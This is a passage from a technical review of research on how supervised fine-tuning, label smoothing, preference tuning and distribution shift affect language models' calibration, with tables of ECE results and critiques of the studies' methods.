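The effect carried over to requests such as naming a random city. Qwen3-14B spread 90% of its probability over an average of 3.5 possible first tokens before training and 194 after hard-target training. The share of distinct answers among 100 samples rose from 11% to 36%. Some other abilities got worse, especially arithmetic, perhaps because the models had been trained to give short answers without reasoning.

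This is strong evidence that SFT can teach a model true probabilities, even when earlier training has left it with very narrow distributions. But the result depends on the fresh draws. If the researchers had drawn one number per prompt and repeated it 32 times, the model would have minimized its training loss by always giving that number. Most SFT datasets are closer to this case, because each prompt has one answer.

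### Instruction tuning and label smoothing

Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, conclude that common SFT practice significantly degrades calibration. They compare open pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions and find that the tuned versions are more overconfident on MMLU. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of SFT if the developers also used preference tuning, as many do. The models that Huang and colleagues fine-tuned themselves provide more useful evidence.

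They trained three models on each of three public instruction datasets, with and without label smoothing. Their smoothed targets put 0.9 on the next token in the demonstration and spread the other 0.1 evenly over the vocabulary. Each cell shows the ECE on MMLU without smoothing, followed by the ECE with it:

| Model | Alpaca | Tulu 3 | OpenHermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.134, 0.094 | 0.096, 0.028 | 0.071, 0.014 |
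| Llama 3 8B | 0.113, 0.073 | 0.050, 0.012 | 0.038, 0.016 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.343, 0.125 | 0.341, 0.020 | 0.353, 0.016 |

Smoothing lowered the ECE in all nine cases and changed accuracy by about one percentage point at most. It also helped on two other benchmarks, HellaSwag and ARC-Easy. (After training on Alpaca, the HellaSwag figures for Mistral and Gemma are identical to three decimal places, which suggests a copying error.)

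Calibration also depended on the dataset. With ordinary SFT, Llama's ECE was 0.113 after training on Alpaca and 0.038 after training on OpenHermes, although the loss was the same. Alpaca is by far the smallest of the three datasets, but they also differ in content, so size may not be the reason.

Smoothing works against the mechanism described above because the loss stops pushing up the target token's probability at about 0.9. It also introduces a small bias, because it pulls the probability of a token that follows 99% of the time down to about 0.89.

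This cap can't fully explain the results on multiple-choice tests, though. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so each wrong token has a target of only 0.0000004. If the evaluator compares only the four answer letters and normalises their probabilities, a model that fits the smoothed targets perfectly still has a confidence above 0.99999. Huang and colleagues also argue, more generally, that smoothing penalises large gaps between logits and helps the model keep more varied internal features. Their argument about features relies on earlier theorems that make strong assumptions, such as that pairs of features are normally distributed.

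Smoothing helped much less with the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3. Huang and colleagues prove that the lowest possible entropy of a model's predictions rises with the size of its vocabulary and falls with the width of its internal representation. A narrow model with a large vocabulary may therefore be unable to become very confident, in which case smoothing has nothing to correct.

But Gemma 2 2B is also narrow, has the largest vocabulary of the three models in the table, and was by far the most overconfident. The paper attributes this overconfidence to Gemma 2's limit on the size of its logits. That is puzzling, because by the paper's own theorem, smaller logits should make high confidence harder to reach.

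### Questions the model could already answer

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, studied whether the effect of a training example depends on what the model already knew. They asked the model each training question many times, with ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt. They called a question known if the model's most likely answer was right every time, and unknown if even random sampling never produced the right answer.

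They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on equal-sized sets of OpenBookQA questions, ranging from entirely unknown to entirely known. Calibration got worse as the share of known questions rose, and replacing just a fifth of the unknown questions with known ones was enough to harm it. The same pattern appeared in three other models, in other datasets, and when they updated all the weights instead of using LoRA.

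The training curves show how this happened. On known questions, accuracy stopped improving after about 200 steps, but confidence kept rising. On unknown questions, accuracy and confidence rose together. On other benchmarks, the confidence of the model trained on known questions also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. It averaged above 85% for both, and the model's AUROC after 600 steps was 0.77, compared with 0.85 for the model trained on unknown questions.

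A similar result follows from the maximum-likelihood argument, although Wang and colleagues present this one as a harmful effect of prior knowledge. A set of questions that the model already gets right isn't representative of the test. The model is right on all of them, so a confidence of 1 gives the lowest loss. With unknown questions, the model's first choice is initially wrong every time, so any confidence in it raises the loss. Sorting the questions this way changed how often the model was right on its training data, which is the frequency its confidence should match.

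Removing known questions does not reliably improve calibration. When Wang and colleagues deleted 25% of them, calibration improved on ARC-Challenge but got worse on OpenBookQA. Deletion also shrinks the training set, which may make the remaining questions easier to memorise, whereas the earlier comparison kept the size constant.

Their own remedy, CogCalib, keeps all the examples but treats them differently. During training, it classes an example as known if the loss on it is below a threshold, which it updates as the model learns. For known examples it adds a penalty on confidence, such as label smoothing. For unknown examples it uses plain cross-entropy, because penalising confidence on all the examples lowered accuracy. These are the results for Llama 3 8B, tested on the benchmark it trained on. WinoGrande, a test of what a word refers to in a sentence, appears with a small and a medium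 training set:

| Benchmark | Training examples | Accuracy after SFT | ECE: SFT | ECE: temperature scaling | ECE: average of three models | ECE: CogCalib with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande (small) | 580 | 78.0% | 0.205 | 0.154 | 0.148 | 0.089 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,119 | 81.4% | 0.165 | 0.123 | 0.131 | 0.048 |
| WinoGrande (medium) | 2,258 | 84.5% | 0.148 | 0.115 | 0.101 | 0.041 |
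| OpenBookQA | 4,452 | 84.8% | 0.112 | 0.099 | 0.060 | 0.025 |
| BoolQ | 8,427 | 90.1% | 0.095 | 0.077 | 0.067 | 0.020 |

After ordinary SFT, the ECE is close to the error rate on every benchmark. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was between 0.96 and 0.996, which is what repeated pushes would produce. The two WinoGrande rows use the same test questions, so comparing them shows the effect of more training data. Four times as many examples lowered the ECE from 0.205 to 0.148, but accuracy rose by about the same amount, so the ECE fell because the model was right more often, not because it was less certain.

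CogCalib clearly improved on ordinary SFT, but its advantage over temperature scaling may be exaggerated. The ECE of 0.099 on OpenBookQA after temperature scaling suggests that the fitted temperature was too low, because a high enough temperature would have brought average confidence down to the accuracy of about 0.85. Xiao and colleagues got larger reductions from temperature scaling on similar tests.

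Fine-tuning on new knowledge can also encourage hallucination, according to a 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues that Wang and colleagues cite, *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* This doesn't contradict the calibration results, because a model that makes up more answers can still be well calibrated if it gives them low confidence. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a higher share of unknown questions generally improved accuracy too, but those were mostly multiple-choice tests, where a model can't invent an answer.

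### Averaging over several fine-tuned models

Averaging the probabilities of three separately fine-tuned models also lowered the ECE on all five benchmarks. All three may memorise the same training labels but can still give different probabilities for an answer to a new question. If two models give an answer a probability of 0.99 and the third gives it 0.01, the average is 0.66, which reflects uncertainty that doesn't show in any single model's probability. The drawback is having to train and run three models.

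Bayesian versions of LoRA apply the same idea with less computation. They estimate a range of settings for the added weights that fit the data about equally well, and average the predictions over that range. Wang and colleagues mention a version that Yang and colleagues published in 2023, but didn't include it in their comparison. They did test a rougher approximation, which averages four predictions made with random parts of the network switched off. On OpenBookQA, it lowered the ECE only from 0.112 to 0.091, compared with 0.060 for three separate models.

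### Ranking across 216 combinations

*Confident in a Confidence Score* covers the widest range of confidence measures, with 12 scores. The study fine-tuned six models, from the small BART to Qwen2.5-14B, on English-to-Afrikaans translation, questions about Wikipedia passages (SQuAD) and school mathematics (GSM8K), giving 216 combinations of task, model and score. Fine-tuning made the score worse in 112 combinations (43 of them statistically significant) and better in 104 (47 statistically significant).

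These figures measure how well confidence ranks answers by quality, although the study calls this calibration. The study uses the prediction-rejection ratio. To compute it, an evaluator discards answers one at a time, starting with the least confident, and tracks the average quality of those that remain. The ratio is 1 if this works as well as discarding the worst answers first, 0 if it works no better than discarding at random, and negative if it works worse than random. Like AUROC, it doesn't measure whether stated probabilities match observed frequencies.

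The nearly even split is also partly an artefact. Several of the scores, such as entropy, are higher when the model is less confident, and the study didn't reverse their signs. For BART on SQuAD, for example, fine-tuning raised the ratio for average token probability by 0.63 and lowered the ratio for average token entropy by 0.64. Both scores became more useful, but the study counts the first change as an improvement and the second as a deterioration.

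Average token probability doesn't have this problem, and its ratio rose in 13 of 18 combinations of model and task. It rose in 11 of the 12 combinations for translation or SQuAD, but in only two of the six for mathematics. Some of the gains may arise because the models weren't really attempting the task before fine-tuning. The study therefore also used the model after one epoch (one pass over the data) as the starting point. By its count, 110 of the 216 combinations then got worse, two of them significantly.

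The study also tracked confidence, measured as average token probability, from one epoch to the next. Confidence rose for between 51% and 68% of test answers, depending on the model and task. For Llama 3.1 on SQuAD, confidence rose in 53% of cases, but the answer also improved in only 8%. This fits the idea that later epochs add confidence without adding much knowledge, although confidence fell almost as often as it rose.

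The number of examples had a limited effect. Varying the training set size between 100, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 examples made a significant difference in 31 of the 216 combinations. When the number of training steps was fixed at 2,500, so that the model went through smaller sets more times, varying the size did so in 13.

### Fine-tuning on a few dozen to a few thousand examples

Memorisation is most severe when developers have little labelled data. In *Adapting Language Models to Produce Good Class Probabilities for Classification Tasks*, Estienne, Vera and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 7B with LoRA on 32 to 2,464 examples. The five tasks ranged from judging whether a film review was positive to sorting bank customers' questions into 77 types.

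The main measure of the probabilities' quality was cross-entropy on new examples, divided by the cross-entropy of a base-rate predictor. A value of 1 means that the model's probabilities are no more useful than the overall frequency of each class. Like the Brier score, this measure reflects both calibration and discrimination. Before fine-tuning, Llama scored above 1 on four of the five tasks, with a high of 2.24, even though the answers it rated most likely were better than guesses.

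SFT usually improved both the answers and the probabilities by a wide margin. Training until the training loss stopped falling gave the best answers but overconfident probabilities. Label smoothing and early stopping gave better probabilities, sometimes with slightly more errors. The best amount of smoothing varied by task, so a developer would have to tune it for each one.

For early stopping, Estienne and colleagues held out 30% of the examples and noted the training step at which the loss on them was lowest. They then trained again on all the examples for that number of steps. The second run gave clearly better probabilities than the first, which trained on 70% of the examples.

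They preferred to let SFT run to the end and correct the probabilities afterwards. The correction multiplies the log-probabilities by one number and can also add a constant for each class. Fitting it on the same examples as SFT achieves nothing, because the model is already calibrated on them. This is the pattern that Carrell and colleagues observed. Setting aside some examples only for the correction would solve this, but would leave fewer for SFT. Their procedure gets around the conflict:

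1. Fine-tune a temporary model on 70% of the examples until the training loss stops falling.
2. Fit the correction to this model's probabilities on the other 30%.
3. Fine-tune a new model on all the examples.
4. Apply the correction from the second step to the new model.

If the temporary model gives a confidence of 0.99 to held-out answers that are right 80% of the time, the correction learns to turn 0.99 into 0.8. The new model has never produced predictions on unseen examples, so the procedure assumes that it is about as overconfident as the temporary model, though it may be slightly less so because it was trained on more data. At every training size tested, combining SFT with the correction matched or beat either one alone on both errors and cross-entropy.

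Temperature scaling, which doesn't add a constant for each class, was often ineffective on models without fine-tuning, because it can't correct their tendency to favour some class names over others.

### Data size, passes and labels

The runs that helped and those that hurt differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Training data | Passes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baldelli and colleagues | 1,988 prompts | 32 visits per prompt, each with a fresh draw | Sampling error fell by a factor of two to four |
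| Xie and colleagues | 5,000 examples per benchmark | About 1.5 | Average ECE fell from 0.163 to 0.034 |
| Xiao and colleagues (2025) | 3,000 questions | 5 | Average ECE fell from 0.174 to 0.045 |
| Estienne and colleagues | 32 to 2,464 texts | Until the training loss stopped falling | Fewer errors, but overconfident probabilities |

Training on the same prompt many times did not harm calibration when the prompt had a new label each time. With fixed labels, short runs were the safest, but the number of passes doesn't determine the result by itself. Xiao and colleagues made five passes and still improved calibration a great deal.

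Their starting models may explain why. These models were badly overconfident and got only 58% of the questions right, so the training set contained many questions that they answered confidently but wrongly. Much of the data was probably "unknown" to them, in Wang and colleagues' terms. Training raised accuracy only to 60%, so the models can't have learned much that would justify higher confidence, and they could lower the loss mainly by becoming less certain.

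BoolQ allows a more direct comparison, because two of the studies trained on its labels with ordinary cross-entropy. Xie and colleagues ended with an ECE of 0.013, and Wang and colleagues with 0.095. The worse result came from the larger training set, with 8,427 examples against 5,000, so a shortage of data can't be the reason. Possible causes include the starting model, the learning rate and when training stopped.

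## Measurements of released models before and after post-training

Developers train the models they release on far more data than the experiments above used. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports 939,104 prompts in the SFT stage for the 7B and 13B versions of OLMo 2, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, while the Qwen3-4B experiment used 5,000 examples per benchmark. Released models therefore show what happens to calibration at full scale, in systems that people use.

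Measurements of released models are weaker evidence about causes. Most developers publish only a base model and an instruct model, which has usually had SFT followed by preference tuning or reinforcement learning. Suppose the ECE is 0.05 for the base model and 0.20 for the instruct model. SFT may have caused the whole rise, or it may have lowered the ECE to 0.03 before DPO raised it to 0.20. Users also prompt the two models differently, because instruct models are trained with a chat template, a set of markers that separates the user's messages from the model's replies. To find out which stage caused a change, researchers need the developer to publish a copy of the model after each stage.

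### GPT-4 and early attempts at repair

OpenAI published the best-known comparison when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. Its two plots show label confidence on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. The ECE was 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 after. Kalai and colleagues reprint the plots and describe them as before and after reinforcement learning, but the first model had only been pretrained, so the difference includes the effect of any SFT in between.

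The plots cover the probabilities of all four options, which makes overconfidence look smaller than in studies of the top answer alone. If a model gives its top answer 0.1 too much probability, the other three options together get 0.1 too little, so the average error per option is 0.05. An ECE of 0.074 could therefore mean that GPT-4 was overconfident in its top answers by about 0.15.

The released GPT-4 was better calibrated than GPT-3.5 on practice questions for the United States medical licensing exam. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that GPT-4's answers with an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time. The paper suggests that calibration may improve with scale, but greater accuracy could explain much of the difference, as it did in some of the fine-tuning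 experiments.

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues measured a model trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. It appeared very miscalibrated at first, but dividing its logits by the same temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on several unrelated tests.

The earlier formula for a right-or-wrong reward with a KL penalty may explain why one temperature can be enough. If the reference model is calibrated, training adds (2*p* − 1)/β to the log-odds of "Yes". When *p* is near 0.5, this multiplies the log-odds by about 1 + 1/(2β), and a temperature equal to that factor undoes the change. A temperature of 2.5 corresponds to a β of about 0.33. Training with that β would turn 0.60 into 0.73 and 0.90 into 0.99, and the temperature would bring them back to 0.60 and 0.86. With β = 0.001, the matching temperature is about 500, and it would bring the 0.90 back to only 0.83. This is only an analogy,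 because the reward for Kadavath and colleagues' model came from preferences about conversations. But it fits their warning that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that one temperature can't fix.

Later work found limits to correcting calibration with a single temperature. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, argue that RLHF shifts calibration by varying amounts, so they predict a separate temperature for each token. Their method improved calibration by 10% to 50% over earlier methods on three benchmarks. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that RLHF generally worsened the log-probabilities of Llama-70B, both by ECE and by a ranking measure, and a single temperature can do little to improve ranking. For ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 2, asking the model to state its confidence worked better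 than estimating probabilities from repeated samples, and when combined with temperature scaling it often cut the ECE by more than half.

### More than 650 evaluations of sampled answers

Nakkiran and colleagues tested their predictions about semantic calibration in over 650 evaluations of base and instruct models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from GSM8K, OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level mathematics), TriviaQA, and SimpleQA, a set of factual questions chosen to be hard for earlier OpenAI models. The prompts asked for a word or phrase, a full sentence, or, in mathematics, chain-of-thought reasoning.

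The prompt for each question included five worked examples, and 50 replies were sampled at a temperature of 1. The estimates use up to 10,000 questions from each dataset, so they are much less noisy than those from small tests.

Nearly all the base models, including models with a billion parameters or fewer, were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. Their calibration error was not correlated with accuracy. Many instruct models were miscalibrated, typically overconfident. With chain-of-thought reasoning on mathematics problems, base models became underconfident, while instruct models were underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct-2.

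Comparing overconfident models across datasets requires care because their calibration error cannot exceed their error rate, which might be 0.1 on an easy test and 0.8 on a hard one. A model reaches this limit when it is certain of every answer. Among the overconfident models, Nakkiran and colleagues saw little relationship between accuracy and calibration error beyond the one this limit imposes.

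The sampling method also slightly inflates low confidences. Suppose a model spreads its replies evenly over 100 answers. Each answer has a true probability of 0.01, but the most common one will typically appear about three times in 50 samples by chance, giving a confidence of 0.06. This pushes towards overconfidence, so the good results for base models on hard questions are more impressive.

The self-prediction test described earlier covered five Qwen2.5 base models, each in all three answer styles. The combinations that did badly on the test were the chain-of-thought cases and the smallest model when it answered in sentences, and these were also poorly calibrated.

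This supports the theory, but less strongly than 15 separate tests would. Most of the failures involve chain-of-thought reasoning, so anything else about reasoning that disturbs calibration would produce a similar pattern. The small model that failed without reasoning is more informative, though it is only one case.

### Models published after each stage

The most useful evidence about SFT comes from Zephyr, a chat model built on Mistral-7B. Its developers published one version after SFT and another after SFT and DPO. According to *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), the model was trained with SFT on conversations from the UltraChat dataset, then with DPO on the UltraFeedback preference dataset. Nakkiran and colleagues measured the semantic calibration of Mistral-7B and both Zephyr versions. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the base model and the SFT version were better calibrated.

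The DPO version started from an SFT model, so this comparison comes much closer to isolating the effect of preference tuning than a comparison of base and instruct models does. It also tests ordinary SFT on written conversations, which the Qwen3-4B experiment didn't. The model stayed fairly well calibrated on trivia and mathematics, even though the conversations don't label answers as right or wrong. This shows that SFT can largely preserve a base model's good calibration, but not that SFT on conversations would repair poor calibration.

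A second series comes from Tülu 3, a post-training recipe that the Allen Institute for AI applied to Llama 3.1. The recipe consists of SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, the same three stages used for OLMo 2. Xiao and colleagues follow the Llama version through pretraining, SFT and DPO, and show that its label confidence is far too high after DPO, with the ECE of 0.195 reported earlier. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) also describes the DPO versions of Tülu 3, OLMo 2 and Mistral as notably overconfident, but, like Xiao and colleagues, it chose its models as suitable targets for a repair method.

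*The Alignment Paradox* counts confident errors at each stage of the Zephyr and Tülu 3 series and reports that DPO and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards increased them by up to 13.7 times. That increase is a serious practical problem, but the number of confident errors doesn't measure calibration. Suppose a model gives 100 of its 1,000 answers a confidence above 0.9, and ten of those are wrong. If training raises the number of answers above 0.9 to 900, and 90 of those are wrong, confident errors have increased ninefold, but confident answers are still right 90% of the time.

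The amount of damage also seems to depend on the training recipe. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) sampled ten replies to each of 200 questions and grouped them by how many words they shared. After all three training stages, Tülu 3 gave ten similar replies to only 0.5% of the questions, compared with 4.0% for Zephyr. The average number of groups per question was 9.46 for the Llama base model, 9.02 after SFT and 9.31 after all three stages, so in this series SFT reduced variety and the later stages restored some of it. Two replies can give the same answer in different words, so these figures are weak evidence about semantic confidence. But they do show that DPO doesn't always make a model give similarly worded replies to the same question.

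### Public models fine-tuned with SFT alone

Another way to separate the stages is to take a released base model and apply only SFT. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, did this with the models and two of the instruction datasets from the earlier label-smoothing study. They tested the results on translated versions of MMLU-style questions: MMLU-ProX, in 29 languages with up to ten options, and GlobalMMLU, in 42 languages with four. Their confidence measure turns each option's perplexity, which reflects its average log-probability per token, into probabilities that sum to 1. Each cell shows the ECE on MMLU-ProX, followed by the ECE on GlobalMMLU:

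| Model | Base | SFT on OpenHermes | SFT on Tulu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.040, 0.051 | 0.171, 0.317 | 0.100, 0.185 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.150, 0.041 | 0.132, 0.053 | 0.129, 0.066 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.143, 0.023 | 0.159, 0.071 | 0.163, 0.073 |

SFT raised the ECE in 10 of the 12 comparisons. These involved no preference tuning, so it can't explain the increases. Both exceptions were for Mistral on MMLU-ProX, where the ECE fell by about 0.02. Label smoothing gave a lower ECE than plain SFT in every case, but Llama's ECE was still above the base model's on both tests.

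The test questions differ from the training data in language and format, so this result doesn't contradict the maximum-likelihood argument, which assumes that they match. But developers also train on general instructions and release models for questions of every kind, and for them the increase matters more than whether the argument's assumptions hold.

The results also suggest that the Zephyr comparison may not generalise to other models. SFT changed Mistral's ECE by no more than 0.025 in either direction, but raised Gemma's by up to 0.27. SFT may harm Mistral-7B's calibration less than that of other models. If so, a Zephyr-style series built on Gemma could have shown a large loss of calibration after SFT, before any DPO.

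### Instruction tuning and the chat template

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* separates the training from the prompt format. In June 2026, it compared six base models with their instruct versions on MMLU, using label confidence. It tested each instruct model twice, once with the base model's plain prompt and once with the chat template. The last column gives the error rate with the template, for comparison with the ECE:

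| Model | Base ECE | Instruct ECE, plain prompt | Instruct ECE, chat template | Error rate, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 0.309 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 0.207 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 0.270 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 0.168 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 0.419 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 0.255 |
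| Average | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 | 0.271 |

Instruction tuning raised the average ECE by 13.1 percentage points, and the chat template added another 2.7. Most of the harm comes from the training, though the paper's results can't show which part of it is responsible. The model families also differ greatly. With the template, the ECE of each of the two Gemma models is close to its error rate, which is about as overconfident as a model with that accuracy can be, while the ECE of each Llama model is only about half its error rate.

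The test was probably small. Fifteen of the 18 accuracies in the comparison are multiples of 1/285 to the precision reported, which suggests that the study used 285 questions. On so few, even a perfectly calibrated model would typically show an ECE of about 0.05. The base models may therefore be better calibrated than their average suggests, and the increase of 0.023 for the larger Llama with a plain prompt could be noise. The increases for Qwen and Gemma are too large to explain this way. (The paper describes its ECE as covering all four options, but the highest values are consistent only with a measure of the top answer.)

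The study also asked each model whether a proposed answer was right. The average ECE of self-evaluation confidence was 0.10 for base models, 0.27 for instruct models with a plain prompt and 0.29 with the template. For stated percentages, the averages were 0.39, 0.55 and 0.61. These figures are high partly because the study proposed all four options in turn, so three quarters of the proposed answers were wrong. A model that rated every option at 85% would have an ECE of 0.60.

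The template raised the ECE of self-evaluation on average but lowered it for three of the six models. The paper attributes the harm to "ownership bias", a tendency to trust an answer more when it appears in the model's own turn. To test this, the paper compares identical answers placed in the model's turn and in the user's message. Placing the answer in the model's turn raised self-evaluation confidence by 0.16 on average and the ECE by 0.10. A developer can therefore reduce overconfidence without retraining by presenting the answer as the user's.

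### Reasoning models and scientific questions

Müller and colleagues compared base, instruct and reasoning models from five providers. On four multiple-choice tests, instruction tuning worsened the label confidence of most model families. Many instruct models put nearly all the probability on one letter for every question, so their confidence could no longer be used to tell reliable answers from unreliable ones. Mistral models were again an exception.

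Reasoning models differed by provider. OpenAI's open gpt-oss models and Mistral's Magistral settled on an option early in their reasoning, and their label confidence rose towards certainty. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 weighed several options at length and kept their probabilities spread out. Their calibration was about as good as that of the base models or better. This contrasts with Qwen3's poor results on MMLU, where the models had to give a letter straight away. Müller and colleagues suspect that the providers' training pipelines explain the differences, but stress that their evidence is observational.

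The second experiment by Müller and colleagues covered 685,000 long answers to science and mathematics questions. Stated confidence clustered around a few high values, while agreement between sampled answers was well calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues used a similar measure but found many instruct models overconfident. One possible reason for the difference is that, on multiple-choice tests, Müller and colleagues had the model judge each option separately as correct or incorrect, whereas Nakkiran and colleagues asked for a single open-ended answer.

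The summary statistic may also miss some errors. Müller and colleagues compare methods partly by the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins. A model whose confidence is always 0.2 too high has a correlation of 1, although its ECE is 0.2. The paper also includes calibration plots and ECE values, which do show this kind of error.

### Current frontier models

Developers have largely stopped publishing the kind of comparison that OpenAI made for GPT-4. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the technical reports and model cards of nine model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. None gives a calibration figure, though all nine give results on dozens of benchmarks. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that most of these benchmarks already involve checking whether each answer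 is right, so developers would only need to record a confidence score for each answer.

Independent researchers can measure the confidence that a closed model states in its reply without access to its token probabilities. *Last Step Matters* (2026) did this for language-model agents on long tasks, asking them to state their confidence with each action. Halfway through, the agents' average stated confidence was 77%, but they succeeded on only 31% of the tasks, and the ECE was 0.46. By the end, average confidence had fallen to 65% and the ECE to 0.34.

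At both points, the ECE equals the difference between average confidence and the success rate, so the agents must have been overconfident or calibrated in every bin. Subtracting a fixed amount from each stated confidence would therefore remove much of the error. These figures measure stated confidence after all stages of training, so they don't show how SFT affected the models' token probabilities.

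## Tests on data unlike the training data

A model that is calibrated on the questions it was trained for can be miscalibrated on the ones people ask. Suppose a model gives 1,000 of its answers a confidence of 0.8. Half come from a group of questions on which it is right 90% of the time, and half from a group on which it is right 70% of the time. The model is calibrated on the mixture, because 800 of the 1,000 answers are right. But it is overconfident by 0.1 for someone who asks only questions from the second group.

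The local loss optimality that Błasiok and colleagues describe doesn't prevent this, as the earlier example with trivia and mathematics showed. A model that could tell the groups apart would lower its cross-entropy by only about 0.03 nats per answer if it gave 0.9 and 0.7 instead.

### When the share of right answers changes

A change in the base rate, the overall share of right answers, can cause larger errors. In the earlier self-evaluation example, the model learned to give every answer a confidence of 0.5 because half of its training answers were wrong and it couldn't tell which. If 90% of the answers are right when the model is used, and nothing else has changed, it is underconfident by 0.4.

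If the model can partly tell right answers from wrong ones, Bayes' rule gives the correction. Let π be the share of right answers in training and π′ the share in use. A confidence of *q* should then become *q*′, where

$$\frac{q'}{1-q'} = \frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

In the example the last factor is 9, so 0.2 should become 0.69 and 0.8 should become 0.97. The formula assumes that right and wrong answers each look the same to the model as they did in training. Under that assumption the AUROC stays the same, so a developer who tracks only ranking won't notice the problem. Temperature scaling can't fix it because it leaves 0.5 unchanged, but Platt scaling can, by adding about 2.2 to every logit. The developer needs an estimate of the new base rate, which grading 100 answers would usually give to within a few percentage points.

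Statisticians call this kind of change label shift. The example with two groups is a covariate shift, in which the mix of questions changes but the chance of a right answer to each question doesn't. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) notes that reweighting the old data can correct for covariate shift only if those chances are unchanged and the old data include every kind of question in the new data. Label shift calls for different corrections, so a developer has to work out which kind of shift has happened.

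### Calibration within many groups at once

A stronger condition, multicalibration, would solve the problem with the two groups. It requires a model to be calibrated within each of a large family of groups, which may overlap. Błasiok and colleagues define it with a family of functions *c*, each of which assigns a weight between −1 and 1 based on the input and the model's prediction. The model is multicalibrated up to γ if every function in the family satisfies

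$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[\,c(x, f(x))\,(y - f(x))\,]\,\big| \le \gamma$$

A function that is 1 on one group and 0 elsewhere tests the model on that group. For the second group in the example, the expectation is 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.8) = −0.05, so the model fails for any γ below 0.05. The test is weaker for small groups, because the error within a group can be as large as γ divided by the group's share of the data. With γ = 0.01, a group that makes up 5% of the data could have an error of 0.2.

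Multicalibration helps with a new mix of questions because the new mix is a reweighted version of the old one. Let *w*(*x*) be the factor by which question *x* has become more common, and let *B* be the largest such factor. If the chance of a right answer to each question is unchanged, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[y - f(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[w(x)\,(y - f(x))]$$

If the family includes *w*/*B*, the average error on the new data is at most *B*γ. Moving from the mixture to the second group alone doubles the frequency of that group's questions, so *B* is 2 and the error is at most 2γ. The bound doesn't cover questions of a kind that never appeared in the old data. Multicalibration also doesn't solve the base-rate problem, because in that case the chance that a given answer is right has changed.

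One way to obtain multicalibration is to find a group with an error above γ, correct the predictions for it, and repeat. Each correction lowers the squared loss by at least γ², so with γ = 0.1 the process ends after at most 100 corrections. Ordinary training might make this procedure unnecessary. For groups that a much smaller network can identify, the theorem about large networks described earlier guarantees multicalibration at most network sizes. Błasiok and colleagues also prove that a penalty on size removes the exceptional sizes. If the smaller network has *k* nodes, minimising the squared loss plus α*n*/(*k* + 2), where *n* is the number of nodes in the network being trained, gives a network that has at most (*k* + 2)/α nodes and is multicalibrated up to an error of √α. For groups that a 100-node network can identify, that limit is 10,200 nodes for an error of 0.1 and about a million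 for an error of 0.01.

The results extend to cross-entropy, but they depend on the assumption that training finds the lowest possible loss. Błasiok and colleagues knew of no experiments that measured multicalibration in large networks trained on massive datasets. We therefore need mainly experiments to tell whether a fine-tuned model's confidence stays calibrated when the data changes.

### New subjects and sources

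An early test used BERT and RoBERTa, two language models from before the era of chatbots. Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, fine-tuned them with cross-entropy on three tasks and then tested them on data from another source. The tasks were judging whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI, then MNLI), spotting paraphrases (questions from Quora, then tweets) and choosing the most plausible continuation of a text (SWAG, then HellaSwag). Each cell shows the ECE for BERT, followed by RoBERTa. The last two columns also refer to the new source, and the temperature comes from the original one:

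| Task | Original source | New source | With temperature scaling | With label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI to MNLI | 0.025, 0.019 | 0.070, 0.036 | 0.036, 0.015 | 0.037, 0.045 |
| Quora to Twitter | 0.027, 0.023 | 0.085, 0.096 | 0.072, 0.079 | 0.063, 0.089 |
| SWAG to HellaSwag | 0.025, 0.018 | 0.126, 0.119 | 0.128, 0.112 | 0.057, 0.021 |

The ECE rose in every case, but on HellaSwag it rose far less than it could have. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 0.82 on SWAG to 0.42 on HellaSwag. Its ECE of 0.119 on HellaSwag means that its average confidence there was at most 0.54, compared with at least 0.80 on SWAG. Its confidence therefore fell by at least 0.26, while its accuracy fell by 0.40. A much smaller model without pretraining had an ECE of 0.40 on the same test. Pretraining seems to help a model lower its confidence when questions become harder.

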